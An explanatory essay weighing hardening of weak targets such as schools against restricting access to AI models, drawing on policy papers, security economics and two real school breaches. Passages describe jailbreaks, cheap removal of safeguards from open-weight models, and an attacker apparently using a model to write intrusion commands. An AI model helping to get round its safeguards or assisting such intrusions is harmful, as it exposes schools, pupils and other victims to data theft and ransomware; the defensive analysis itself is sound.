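# Hardening weak targets or restricting AI users: two strategies against AI-assisted attacks

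## Two ways to lower the risk from AI-assisted attacks

An AI-assisted attack is an attack on a computer system in which the attacker uses an AI model for part of the work, such as finding a weakness in the software or writing an email that tricks an employee. Defenders can lower the risk in two broad ways. Hardening makes a target more difficult to break into, or quicker to recover, whatever tools the attacker has. Access restriction limits who may use an AI model, or what the model will do for them. Most governments and AI companies do some of both, but they disagree over which deserves more money and attention, and over how long restrictions can stay effective. The choice matters most for weak targets, which are organisations and devices with little security and few means to improve it, such as schools, small clinics and home cameras.

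### One attack on a school

In this invented example, a secondary school has 900 pupils, one part-time technician and a server that staff can reach from home. An attacker has an AI model read the school's website, list the staff and write to the finance officer in the head teacher's style. The finance officer follows a link in the email and types in a password, which gives the attacker an ordinary staff account. The server's software has a flaw, an error in the code that lets an outsider do things its maker never intended. Five months ago the maker released a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but the technician has not installed it. The model writes code that exploits the flaw, and the attacker takes over the server, copies the pupils' medical records and runs ransomware, malicious software that locks the school's files so the attacker can demand payment. The school refuses to pay.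 It closes for four days, and the records appear online.

A more diligent technician would have stopped this attack by installing the patch. Patching doesn't work against a zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before any patch exists. The school then depends on its other barriers: a second login step after the password, tight limits on what each account can open, and a backup that the attacker cannot reach. All of these measures are hardening, and they work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the email.

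Restricting access would have interrupted the attack at the AI model. The available methods depend on whether the model is closed or open-weight. A closed model runs on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can train the model to refuse, filter requests and responses, ban the attacker's account, or reserve the model's hacking abilities for security teams whose identity has been checked. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and run it on their own machine. Nobody can ban that user, so any restriction has to come before the release.

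*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a causal chain of five steps from an AI capability to the damage it does. Each of the measures above acts at some point in this chain.

| Step | In the invented attack | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can write such emails and code | Restriction: leave the ability out, or train the model to refuse |
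| Diffusion | The model becomes available to the attacker | Restriction: gradual release, identity checks, account bans |
| Use | The attacker has the model write the email and the code | Avoidance: take staff details off the website, threaten punishment |
| Initial harm | The attacker gets into the server | Defence: staff training, patches, limits on who can open records |
| Impact | The school closes and the records leak | Remedy: backups, a rehearsed recovery plan, compensation |

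Bernardi and colleagues group avoidance, defence and remedy as "adaptation", which means anything that lowers the expected damage without changing the capability or the number of people who have it. Hardening here includes defence, remedy and any avoidance that targets can carry out themselves. The threat of prosecution is not part of either hardening or restricting AI users.

The same paper gives several reasons to expect restriction to weaken over time. Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, so more and smaller developers will be able to do it, and some of them will release models without safeguards. Small teams with the weights can remove safeguards at little cost. Users of closed models can get around them with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering what it should refuse. Models also leak onto the open internet, as Meta's Llama did a week after the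 company began giving it to researchers on request. Bernardi and colleagues still want adaptation alongside restriction. Their chain is a tool for finding measures, and they don't say which of their examples would work.

### What a restriction costs

Restrictions also stop people who mean no harm. The technician at the invented school might want to ask a model how an outsider could break into the server, and the attacker would ask the same thing in much the same words. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the misuse-use tradeoff, the balance between the harmful use a restriction prevents and the legitimate use it blocks. They propose to estimate it as the product of two ratios:

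*Value Ratio* = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

*Targetedness Ratio* = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on the misuses ÷ average effect on the uses)

Multiplied together, they come to the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a product above 1 favours the restriction. (One sentence of the paper defines the Targetedness Ratio the other way up. The equation and the rest of the argument treat a higher figure as better.)

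Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people ask a model for a million persuasive emails, that a thousand of the requests come from criminals, and that a criminal's email does a hundred times as much harm as an ordinary one does good. The Value Ratio is then about 0.1. A filter that blocks half of the criminal requests and 5% of the honest ones has a Targetedness Ratio of 10, so the product is 1 and the filter prevents as much harm as it causes. If half of the blocked criminals then reword the request or take it to another model, while the honest users give up, the product drops to 0.5 and the filter does more harm than good. Real filters can be worse. Anderljung and Hazell cite an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that caught 26% of it and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing, a ratio of just under three.

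Restrictions on capabilities tend to be blunt, they argue, because they act far from the harm. A mail filter at the school can check the actual message and its recipient, while the model's developer sees only a request for a polite email about an invoice. This is partly why societies mostly deal with intentional harm late in the chain, by limiting the damage and punishing the offender. Exceptions include treaties on chemical weapons and the "geofences" that make commercial drones hover at a virtual boundary.

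Anderljung and Hazell name three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting a capability: other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high, and there is a targeted way to restrict it. They use nuclear weapons as an example of the first, since there is little defence against one after launch. It is less clear that schools meet this condition, because effective defences against the hypothetical attack exist but the school had not put them in place. Someone who thinks the school could do so with help will consider other measures sufficient, while anyone who thinks it never will is going to want AI companies to restrict the capability. Closing one school does far less harm than a nuclear strike, but one attacker with a capable model could target many schools.

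How precisely a restriction can target misuse depends on the capability. Anderljung and Hazell discuss spear phishing, the tailored deception the finance officer fell for, and doubt that a model could refuse to write such emails without also refusing ordinary marketing. A determined attacker could also retrain a model to write them. They still see a case for offering advanced language models only through the developer's own service, where the developer can log suspicious requests and investigate users who keep making them. That restriction barely affects honest users, and much of its value comes after an attack, when somebody has to trace it. Identity checks can similarly limit misuse with less burden on honest users, because a verified security team keeps its access.

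### Nonproliferation and the adaptation buffer

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest argument for restriction. It argues that states should keep AI that can serve as a weapon away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as they do with enriched uranium. The paper calls this "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear policy.

Their reasoning starts from the balance between offence and defence. A browser like Chrome gets frequent updates, so its defenders can keep up with attackers. In power grids and water systems, flaws stay open for years or even decades, a problem they call "patch lag". Some of these systems can never be shut down long enough to update. Others depend on software whose maker has gone out of business, or on old versions that the rest of the equipment needs. Defenders have to close every hole because an attacker needs only one.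 If AI lets novices find the holes automatically, giving everyone the same AI helps attackers more than defenders.

From this, Hendrycks and his co-authors derive three lines of control. Compute security means knowing where every high-end AI chip is, through licences for sellers, inspections and chips that can report their own location. Information security means protecting model weights from theft. They aim to keep out terrorist groups and disloyal insiders, since they think it implausible to keep out a superpower. The third line is safeguards on the models, with identity checks so that legitimate researchers can get capabilities withheld from anonymous users. They consider such safeguards fairly robust when developers layer them, and point to systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before anyone got through.

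The point about patch lag applies readily to schools, and the hypothetical technician who is five months behind is a mild case. The rest of the argument applies less well. The decision chart from Hendrycks and colleagues recommends limiting a technology when it favours attackers and the harm is catastrophic. It labels cases where attackers have the advantage but the harm stays local "debateable", and one closed school is local harm. Their discussion of open-weight models also draws the line at biology, giving a model with the skill of an expert virologist as an example of one that states should agree never to release. A model that could break into every school in a country at once would be harder to classify, and they do warn of AI programs that coordinate attacks on many targets simultaneously.

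In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the premises of the case for strict nonproliferation: AI may well make massively harmful attacks easier, enough people would attempt them, and society is not ready. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the risk. Her objection rests on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns the most advanced models at any given time, which cost more to train every year and which few companies can build. A fixed-capability target concerns one level of skill, such as the ability to help a novice hack a power grid. The cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly once somebody has reached it. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The computing for it cost an estimated $4.6 million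 or more, and within two years another company was offering the same performance for a tenth of that.

Misuse is a fixed-capability problem, meaning that an attacker needs a model good enough for a particular task, not the best one available. The attacker in the invented case needs only a model that can attack a server five months behind on its patches. Toner estimates that an AI task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. She compares the situation to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. Inspectors start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls become more invasive and less effective.

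Restriction can still give defenders time. Toner calls the gap between the first appearance of a capability and its wide availability the adaptation buffer. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do, so they can train the operators of critical systems, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software before attackers have them, and plan for recovery. Toner disclaims expertise in cybersecurity and offers these suggestions as sketches. Delaying wide release lengthens the buffer, and Toner favours the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for a while. Forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner also lengthens it, because preparation can start earlier.

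Some people respond that the frontier still matters most, because the best models can defend against anything weaker. Toner grants that this may work in some cases and treats it as one use of the buffer. It would do little for the hypothetical school, because no model was protecting its server.

Toner acknowledges that the plan could fail because the buffer is too short or the necessary changes are too hard to make. Someone may also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer at all. Toner does not "particularly like our chances" if several such threats arrive together within a few years.

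### Resilience, and the case for extraordinary measures

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, go further against restriction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the main defences against misuse must be downstream of the model. They also use phishing as their example. Looking up an employee, finding out what the employee has posted and writing a persuasive message are each innocent tasks, and only the attacker can see that they are being combined to do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. Unlike Hendrycks and his co-authors, they think refusal training is inherently brittle and that developers are unlikely ever to fix this, though they accept that the training slows down casual offenders.

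Their preferred strategy is resilience, the capacity of a system to take a shock and keep working. It includes hardening, early-warning systems and legal protection for researchers. They think nonproliferation creates a single point of failure. If the weights leak, or a rival learns to train an equivalent model, a society that relied on the restriction has no other defense. Restriction can also hurt defenders, because a model that refuses to look for flaws can't help the people who want to fix them.

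In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) calls that essay one of the best things written about AI, then considers whether it is wrong. Other technologies have set off arms races between attack and defence that settled into a new balance. But Thompson points out that cars did not turn themselves into fighter jets, and AI that helps to build better AI might transform itself in a comparable way. In April, in the podcast notes to *The Most Powerful and Dangerous AI Model Yet*, Thompson (2026) had described a concrete source of this worry, Claude Mythos Preview. The AI company Anthropic withheld this model from the public and shared it with a small group of companies so that they could look for their own flaws. Thompson raised the suspicion that this was marketing, but cited independent test results as evidence against it.

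Kapoor and Narayanan replied in a second essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its developers did not foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary rules, including bans on selling products that are too dangerous. They add that Thompson does not say what the rules would be. Unforeseen abilities are also a serious concern for Toner's plan, because part of the buffer comes from forecasting. If nobody sees a capability coming, defenders get only the time that a restriction gives them.

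The reply lists three features that make a government measure extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, it burdens companies that did not commit the harm, and it bypasses the normal legislative process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification has to be. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once imposed export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible. When worms spread across the early internet and teenagers knocked large websites offline, software makers paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their code automatically and got better at patching, and nobody restricted access to computers.

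That history is more encouraging for companies that write software than for schools, which mostly buy theirs and can't repair it. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools and hospitals among the systems "at real risk", and want experts with AI tools to probe them for weaknesses, as technology companies already do with their own products. They also concede that the US federal government has done little. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and they consider the government poor at all of this. Restricting a handful of AI companies takes one order from the president, which makes it attractive even to people who doubt that the restrictions will last.

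### How much the two sides share

The two positions are closer than their vocabulary suggests. Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, say they want a delay of a year or two before the open release of new capabilities, protection against theft by China, and time for defenders to adapt. Toner supports much the same. Toner reads Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang as an exception, because they want to prevent the spread of the capability indefinitely. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing new models in stages to give society time. Kapoor and Narayanan, who in 2025 expected automated flaw-finding to favour defenders, wrote in 2026 that AI might upset the balance and that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run".

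"Restrict briefly, then harden" is also close to what companies and governments have been doing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes Anthropic's limited release of Mythos (Project Glasswing) and a parallel OpenAI programme as attempts to give defenders a head start. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes of a "preparation time" before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. In early June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily let US agencies test new models for 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats, do middle powers have agency?* (2026). When such an order was still a rumour, Kapoor and Narayanan placed it low on their scale of extraordinary measures and thought it could help defenders if the government did it well.

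Some doubt that restricting AI users can still give defenders more time. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning about AI and cyber threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as an admission that nobody can now confine AI's cyber capabilities to well-meaning users.

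Even if restrictions give defenders time, it is short compared with the delay in patching. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most, while the systems that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe get patches only after years. A brief restriction therefore helps a weak target only if someone uses the time to secure it, and the early evidence is discouraging. Aspen Digital reviewed the months after the Mythos announcement and found that new models had sped up the discovery of flaws but not the fixing of them. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, compare managed access to a quarantine during a pandemic, which helps only if people use the weeks it gains to make vaccines and get them to patients.

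## Why small targets stay insecure and what cheap attacks change

Most criminals who break into computers want money, so they look for attacks that bring in more than they cost. An attack pays when

*p* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what the attacker gains if it does, and *c* is the cost of the attempt, including the attacker's own time.

Suppose a small clinic would pay $5,000 to get its files back, and an attempt to lock them has a 2% chance of success. Each attempt would bring in $100 on average. If someone has to spend days studying the clinic's staff and software, at a cost of $2,000, the attack isn't profitable. If an AI model does the same work for $50, attacking this clinic and others like it becomes profitable, even though their security hasn't changed.

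Hardening lowers *p*. If a second login step and prompt patching cut the chance of success to 0.5%, the expected gain falls to $25 and the $50 attack loses money again. The clinic has to get below 1% to make the attack unprofitable. At 1.5%, fewer attacks would succeed, but the clinic would still be worth attacking. A backup lowers *V*, because a clinic that can restore its own files has less reason to pay. Access restriction raises *c*, because an attacker who loses the capable model has to do the work by hand or supervise a worse model. At the original 2%, any cost above $100 deters the attack.

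The inequality says little about people who attack for other reasons, such as a pupil with a grudge or a foreign intelligence service.

### Why criminals left most insecure users alone

In 2011 about two billion people were using the internet, and most of them ignored most security advice. In one survey, 90% of respondents reused passwords across accounts. If security were only as strong as its weakest link, criminals should have been robbing most of these people repeatedly. Yet estimates suggest that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) tries to explain this gap.

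Their answer is that a criminal who attacks millions of strangers can't tell in advance which of them are careless. He finds out by attacking, so he spends resources on failed attacks as well as successful ones. His return therefore depends on the average *p* and *V* across everyone he attacks. The bank may also catch the fraud after he gets in, which lowers his return further.

Florêncio and Herley consider a bank customer who has $100 in her account and uses her dog's name as the password. Suppose that 1% of customers do this, that software can find the dog's name for 1% of customers, and that it can find the bank username for 1%. All three are true of one customer in a million. An attack this simple also attracts competitors. If a hundred of them get into the same account, each can expect a hundredth of the $100, so an attacker who tries a million customers can expect to earn $1.

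The careless customer escapes attack because other people took more care or were careless in a different way. Economists call this free riding, and it protects her as long as the attack stays unprofitable.

The model covers consumers and attackers who don't know them. It leaves out organisations, and it fits a school less well than a household. A school is worth more to an attacker, and it is easier to single out because it publishes its name, address and staff list.

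But picking out victims used to take a lot of work. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) separates scalable attacks, which take almost the same effort however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which need work on each victim. Targeted attackers reach far fewer people and must make up for this by choosing richer ones. That is hard when wealth is concentrated, and by Herley's figures fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. A small clinic was too much work for a targeted attacker, and a generic attack would often miss whatever was particular about its systems.

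Developing an attack also has a large fixed cost, which an attacker pays once, before reaching any victim. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams predict that mass attackers will therefore use only one flaw in each version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones while the old ones still work. Records of mass attacks matched all three predictions. This delay gives organisations that patch late some extra time, but only while the fixed cost stays high.

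### Why defenders spend too little

Owners who are never attacked have little reason to spend money on security. But many owners would spend too little even under regular attack, because others bear much of the loss. Anderson and Moore (2006), in *The Economics of Information Security*, compare insecurity to air pollution because people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear the full consequences. When criminals take over a home camera and use it to attack a website, the camera's owner may never notice. If they copy a school's medical records, the school has to deal with the disruption, but the pupils permanently lose their privacy.

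Anderson and Moore's best evidence comes from bank cards. American banks had to refund a disputed transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating. British banks generally got away with insisting that their cash machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying, yet they spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore think bank staff became careless because they knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously.

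Security is also often a joint effort. The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, models a group whose members each choose how much effort to put in, and compares three ways in which their efforts can combine:

- **Total effort:** safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts. The member with the most to gain relative to the cost does all the work and the rest free ride. The group as a whole does too little.
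- **Weakest link:** safety depends on the smallest effort. Nobody gains by doing more than the least motivated member.
- **Best shot:** safety depends on the largest effort, so one capable member is enough.

Florêncio and Herley's mass attacker is close to the first case, because his return depends on how careful the whole crowd is. A shared network can be the second case. For example, ten schools might share a network where a stolen password at any of them opens the records of all ten. Nine are willing to pay for good security, but the tenth can afford almost none. Whatever the nine spend on their own security beyond the tenth school's level is wasted, so they would do better to pay for the tenth school's security.

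The shortfall comes from differences between the members. In Varian's model, if all ten schools had the same costs and the same amount to lose, each would choose the level of security that is best for the group. When members differ, adding more makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because each new member may be the weakest yet.

Varian shows that when security depends on total effort, it works to hold the member who can prevent failure most cheaply liable for everyone else's losses. In a weakest-link system, making members pay for any failure is not enough in general. A court or regulator has to set a standard of due care and hold members who fall below it liable. This is an economic argument for minimum security standards, although someone still has to fund members who can't afford to meet them.

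Buyers also can't tell how secure a product is. Anderson and Moore borrow an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Nobody with a good car will sell at the average price of $1,500, so the price drops to about $1,000 and only bad cars are sold. Software works in much the same way. A school comparing two camera systems can see the price and the picture quality but can't check the code, and often the maker doesn't know how secure the system is either. A company that spends a year on testing can't charge for it and may lose the market to a rival that shipped sooner.

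### How much a firm should spend, and for whose benefit

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, calculate how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information when it counts only its own losses. Let *t* be the chance that somebody attacks, *v* the chance that the attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more, and *λ* the money the firm then loses. The expected loss is *v* × *t* × *λ*. If the firm spends an amount *z*, the chance of success falls from *v* to some lower value *S*, and the firm gains

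(*v* − *S*) × *t* × *λ* − *z*

It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That point depends on how fast *S* falls as *z* rises. Gordon and Loeb assume that each dollar helps less than the one before, and they study two families of curves with this property, *S* = *v*/(α*z* + 1)^β and *S* = *v*^(α*z* + 1). The constants α and β describe how effectively spending reduces *S*. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss, and usually much less.

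Suppose a hypothetical school has a 25% chance of being attacked this year, half of all attacks would succeed, and a successful attack would cost it $400,000. Its expected loss is $50,000, so by Gordon and Loeb's result it should never spend more than about $18,400 on security. If the first family applies with β = 1, and α is such that spending $12,500 halves the chance that an attack succeeds, then $12,500 is also the best amount to spend, and it reduces the expected loss by $25,000. Halving the chance again would take another $25,000 and save only $12,500 more.

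Suppose the attack would also cost pupils and their families $1.2 million, none of which the school has to pay. The second $25,000 spent on protection still saves the school $12,500, but it also saves the families $37,500. Counting everyone's losses, the best amount to spend is $37,500, three times what the school would choose for itself and double the 37% ceiling on its own loss. A head teacher who follows the rule can therefore make a sound decision for the school's budget that is poor for the pupils. Either the school has to bear more of the families' loss, or somebody else has to pay for the extra protection.

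The result also rests on assumptions that suit a medium-sized company better than a weak target. The firm is indifferent to risk, decides once, faces a single threat and can't suffer a catastrophic loss. It already has some security in place, so even a small extra sum does some good. Many small organisations would first have to find somebody who understands the problem. Gordon and Loeb note that if such fixed costs are high enough, the best amount to spend is nothing. With their second family of curves, spending nothing can be best even without fixed costs. In one of their numerical examples, this happens once the chance of a successful attack exceeds roughly 70%, because protection would then cost more than it saves.

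Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% figure held for every curve that meets their conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson showed that it doesn't by constructing curves for which the best investment comes close to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition, he got it close to 100%. He also saw no reason to think that either of the original families of curves describes a real organisation. The University of Maryland, where Gordon and Loeb developed the model, still offers the figure as a budgeting benchmark in an article from Maryland Smith Research (2026), which adds that firms can update the inputs as threats change.

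For AI-assisted attacks, the most important of those inputs is *t*, the chance of an attack. Cheaper attacks raise *t*, and if it doubles to 50% for the invented school, the best amount to spend rises from $12,500 to about $22,900. The profit inequality suggests that hardening can also lower *t*, since criminals have no reason to try a target that doesn't pay. Gordon and Loeb treat *t* as something the firm can't influence, so their model misses that benefit and probably undervalues any measure that deters attackers altogether.

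### What AI does to the cost of an attack

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to language models. They define the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing code to exploit it. An attack on a program with 10,000 users is cheaper to develop than one on a program with 10 million, but far less than a thousand times cheaper. Criminals have therefore concentrated on popular software and used generic methods such as ransomware, which work on almost anybody. They could reach many victims or tailor an attack to each one, which the paper calls breadth and depth, but could hardly ever do both. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to change this, because a model can do the work on each victim that used to need a person.

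They tested the idea with the models of early 2025, and in several cases put a price on it.

| Task | Result | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Look for flaws in 200 browser extensions with under 1,000 users each | 19 confirmed flaws, 3 of them serious | $270 |
| Find passwords in half a million emails from the energy company Enron | Over 600, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool | $60 to $100, against $1.50 for the tool |
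| Find material for blackmail in the same emails | An employee's extramarital affair | Several thousand dollars for the full set (an estimate) |
| Send $500 from an online bank account through a hijacked web page | Completed in 18 steps | About $3 |

The extensions come closest to a test of weak targets. Each serious flaw cost $90 in model use, excluding the labour of checking the model's findings and turning a flaw into an attack. The model couldn't test its own findings, so Carlini and colleagues checked by hand all 54 extensions in which it reported problems, and 35 were false alarms. For comparison, companies with millions of users pay outsiders an average of $501 for reporting a flaw of this type. Carlini and colleagues concluded that attacking such small programs was very unlikely to be profitable at the time. They wrote to the extensions' developers about the flaws. One replied and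 fixed the problem, and the others never answered.

The bank transfer was more a demonstration of skill than a working theft. The researchers put the hijacking code into the page themselves. The real bank also asks for a second confirmation before it sends money to a new recipient, an ordinary hardening measure that would have stopped the $3 attack.

The measurements from 2025 show that models could do much of the work, but usually at too high a price to be worthwhile for a criminal. The claim that small victims will become profitable is a forecast that rests mainly on falling prices. Carlini and colleagues compare OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with the original GPT-4. The newer model was better at finding passwords in the Enron emails and cost less than a hundredth as much. A similar fall would cut the model's share of the cost of finding a serious extension flaw from $90 to less than a dollar. The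 attacker would then mostly be paying people to check the results, a job Carlini and colleagues expected models to take over too.

They have turned out to be largely right. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, ran an autonomous system called NOVA on 3,915 open-source projects for two months in 2026. It confirmed 14,090 flaws, 99.4% of them new, according to THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026). This shows that AI can find flaws in bulk. It is weaker evidence about profit, because a criminal earns nothing from a flaw until he uses it on someone who will pay.

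AI may raise *V* as well as lower *c*. Carlini and colleagues point out that many ransomware victims would pay more to keep something private than to get their files back, and that a model can search stolen messages and photographs for it. If that becomes common, backups will protect victims less than they do now, because restoring the files doesn't stop the thief from publishing them. The model's mistakes hardly matter to the attacker. If a tenth of the attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the income.

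The customer with the dog's name as her password would be in more danger too. Carlini and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model could gather personal details from social media and use them to guess passwords. If it found half of all dogs' names and half of all bank usernames, where the older software found 1% of each, the attack would work on one customer in 400. Each attempt would then be worth 25 cents to an attacker with no competitors. If an attempt cost one cent, more attackers would join until about 25 were sharing each account and none made a profit. The customer would still lose her $100, because competition reduces what each attacker earns but protects victims only if it deters every attacker from starting.

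So far, AI seems mostly to have made familiar attacks faster. In research that THE Journal collected from around the time of the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, phishing, stolen passwords, badly configured systems and services left open to the internet were still among the main risks. Problems with logins or access rights featured in 75% of completed investigations. Security companies supplied much of this research, and they mainly see their own customers, who are likely to be better protected than a typical school. These companies also sell protection, so they have little reason to play down the threat, which makes their finding that the methods are old more believable.

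If the methods are old, the old defences should still work, but the speed of the attacks is harder to deal with. The same research found that some attackers needed less than 30 minutes to get from the first machine they entered to others on the network. A large company may have staff watching at all hours who can cut them off in that time. A school with a part-time technician will probably find out the next morning, so it has to rely on measures that work while nobody is watching.

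## Schools: ransomware, data theft and shared defences

Real attacks on schools can look much like the invented one. In September 2026 criminals broke into a group of British schools, copied financial files and encrypted 37 machines, and an AI model seems to have entered some of the commands. The security company Bitdefender investigated and called it the first such case it had documented in Europe. A much larger theft of pupils' records, from the American software company PowerSchool in December 2024, required only a stolen password. The two incidents call for different kinds of hardening, and restricting AI would probably not have stopped either.

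### Nine days in a school network

The British attack used 3AM, a ransomware operation that supplies its encryption program to other criminals, known as affiliates. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu), Bitdefender's report on the case, attributes the break-in to one of them. Nobody knows how the affiliate first got in. According to the timeline in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026), the first recorded activity came on 10 September, when the attacker took passwords stored in the schools' backup system. On 12 and 13 September the attacker used stolen administrator passwords to test connections to other machines. The next day the attacker created two administrator accounts as a way back in. The attacker then copied 40 financial files.

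The schools kept their accounts and computers in separate directories, called domains, which did not accept each other's users. On 19 September the attacker linked three domains so that an account from one could log in to the others. This took about three hours and put 50 machines within reach. The attacker then tried to remove the security software, and they encrypted 37 of the machines. Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien*, adds that the attacker deleted backups of the machines' system settings.

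Apart from the encryption program, the attacker used legitimate software, mostly tools that come with Windows. That is normal for ransomware. In an earlier Bitdefender analysis of about 700,000 security incidents, 84% of the serious attacks involved such tools.

Baciu infers mainly from timing that the attacker used AI. On 13 September the attacker ran a command, ran it again unchanged 41 seconds later, and changed one detail 49 seconds after that. After another 47 seconds, the attacker replaced the whole command with one for a different tool. A person would normally need much longer for the rewrite than for the small change. Over nine retries, the gap stayed between 40 and 101 seconds, however much the command had changed. Moving on to a new task took minutes, and simpler commands earlier that day had come two to sixteen minutes apart. Baciu thinks a person read the results and chose each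 next step, while a model wrote the retries.

The attacker also tried to reach the backup software through a port and a login method that don't match the manual, a typical mistake for a model working from memory. Other signs were that the scripts came in numbered revisions and labelled their own output. In Baciu's interpretation, linking the domains also looked like work for a model, because it consists of fiddly configuration in which one wrong detail stops everything and the error message usually points to the fix.

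This evidence doesn't prove that an agent was running inside the network. A well-prepared criminal with a folder of ready-made scripts could also switch tools in 47 seconds, though that would explain the wrong login method less well. Bitdefender couldn't examine the machine the attacker worked from, so it doesn't know which model the attacker used, whether the model ran locally or on a company's servers, or whether a person was copying text between the model and the network.

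Nine days passed between the first recorded activity and the encryption, so ordinary defences had more time to work than in the fast attacks of the previous section, where some intruders moved to other machines within half an hour. New links between domains are rare, and Baciu thinks an alert for one takes little effort to set up, though it only helps if somebody reads it or a program acts on it. Ladner notes that the rapid retries were "loud" and easy to detect, so the AI may have made this attacker more visible.

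Bitdefender's other recommendations are just as familiar:

- keep the administrator accounts of separate domains separate, and don't store their passwords in one place
- treat the backup system as something an attacker will go for
- restrict the running of commands on other machines
- block command-line tools on machines that never use them
- put protective software on every machine

Bitdefender sells the software in the last item, but the attacker did work from a machine without any such software. The other four are mostly changes to settings, and they mainly require time from someone who knows how to make them.

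### PowerSchool: one password and thousands of schools

PowerSchool makes a student information system, the database where a school keeps names, addresses, health concerns and, in the United States, Social Security numbers. The company says its software holds information on more than 62 million pupils and teachers for over 18,000 customers, according to Campus Safety's *PowerSchool Data Breach* (2025).

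PowerSchool's support staff could reach customers' databases through a web portal. On 19 December 2024 somebody used a stolen support account to do the same, and kept coming back until 28 December. CrowdStrike's *Interim Fact Sheet for PowerSchool Group LLC* (2025), the security company's first summary of its investigation, reports no malware and no access beyond what the web pages allowed. CrowdStrike's monitoring software was already running throughout PowerSchool's systems, and a CrowdStrike team was looking for threats around the clock. These defences would have been good against the 3AM affiliate, but they were poorly suited to stopping someone who had a valid password and used only the portal's normal functions.

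A second login step would probably have stopped the PowerSchool breach. Hicks Morley's *School Board Update*, a law firm's summary of the Ontario privacy commissioner's findings, lists the lack of this step and "always on" remote maintenance access among the weaknesses. An intruder had used the same support credentials earlier, between 16 August and 17 September, according to MSSP Alert's *PowerSchool data breach preceded by months long system compromise*, and CrowdStrike noted that changing them promptly could have averted much of the loss. PowerSchool's logs were too limited to establish whether the same person was behind both intrusions.

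Press reports put the number of affected students above 60 million, though PowerSchool had not confirmed a total. FIPA's *School boards caught unprepared in mass student data breach* reports that about 5.2 million Canadians were among the victims. PowerSchool paid a ransom, but the attacker also demanded money from individual school boards, including those in Toronto and Peel.

| | 3AM | PowerSchool |
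|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity | 10–19 September 2026 | 19–28 December 2024, with an earlier intrusion in August and September |
| Way in | Unknown | Stolen password for a support account |
| Damage | 37 machines encrypted, 40 financial files copied | Records of millions of pupils and staff copied |
| Role of AI | Inferred from behaviour, model unknown | None identified |
| Most useful defences | Separate administrator accounts, protected backups, software on every machine | Second login step, prompt password change, remote access only when needed |

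### How well schools protect themselves

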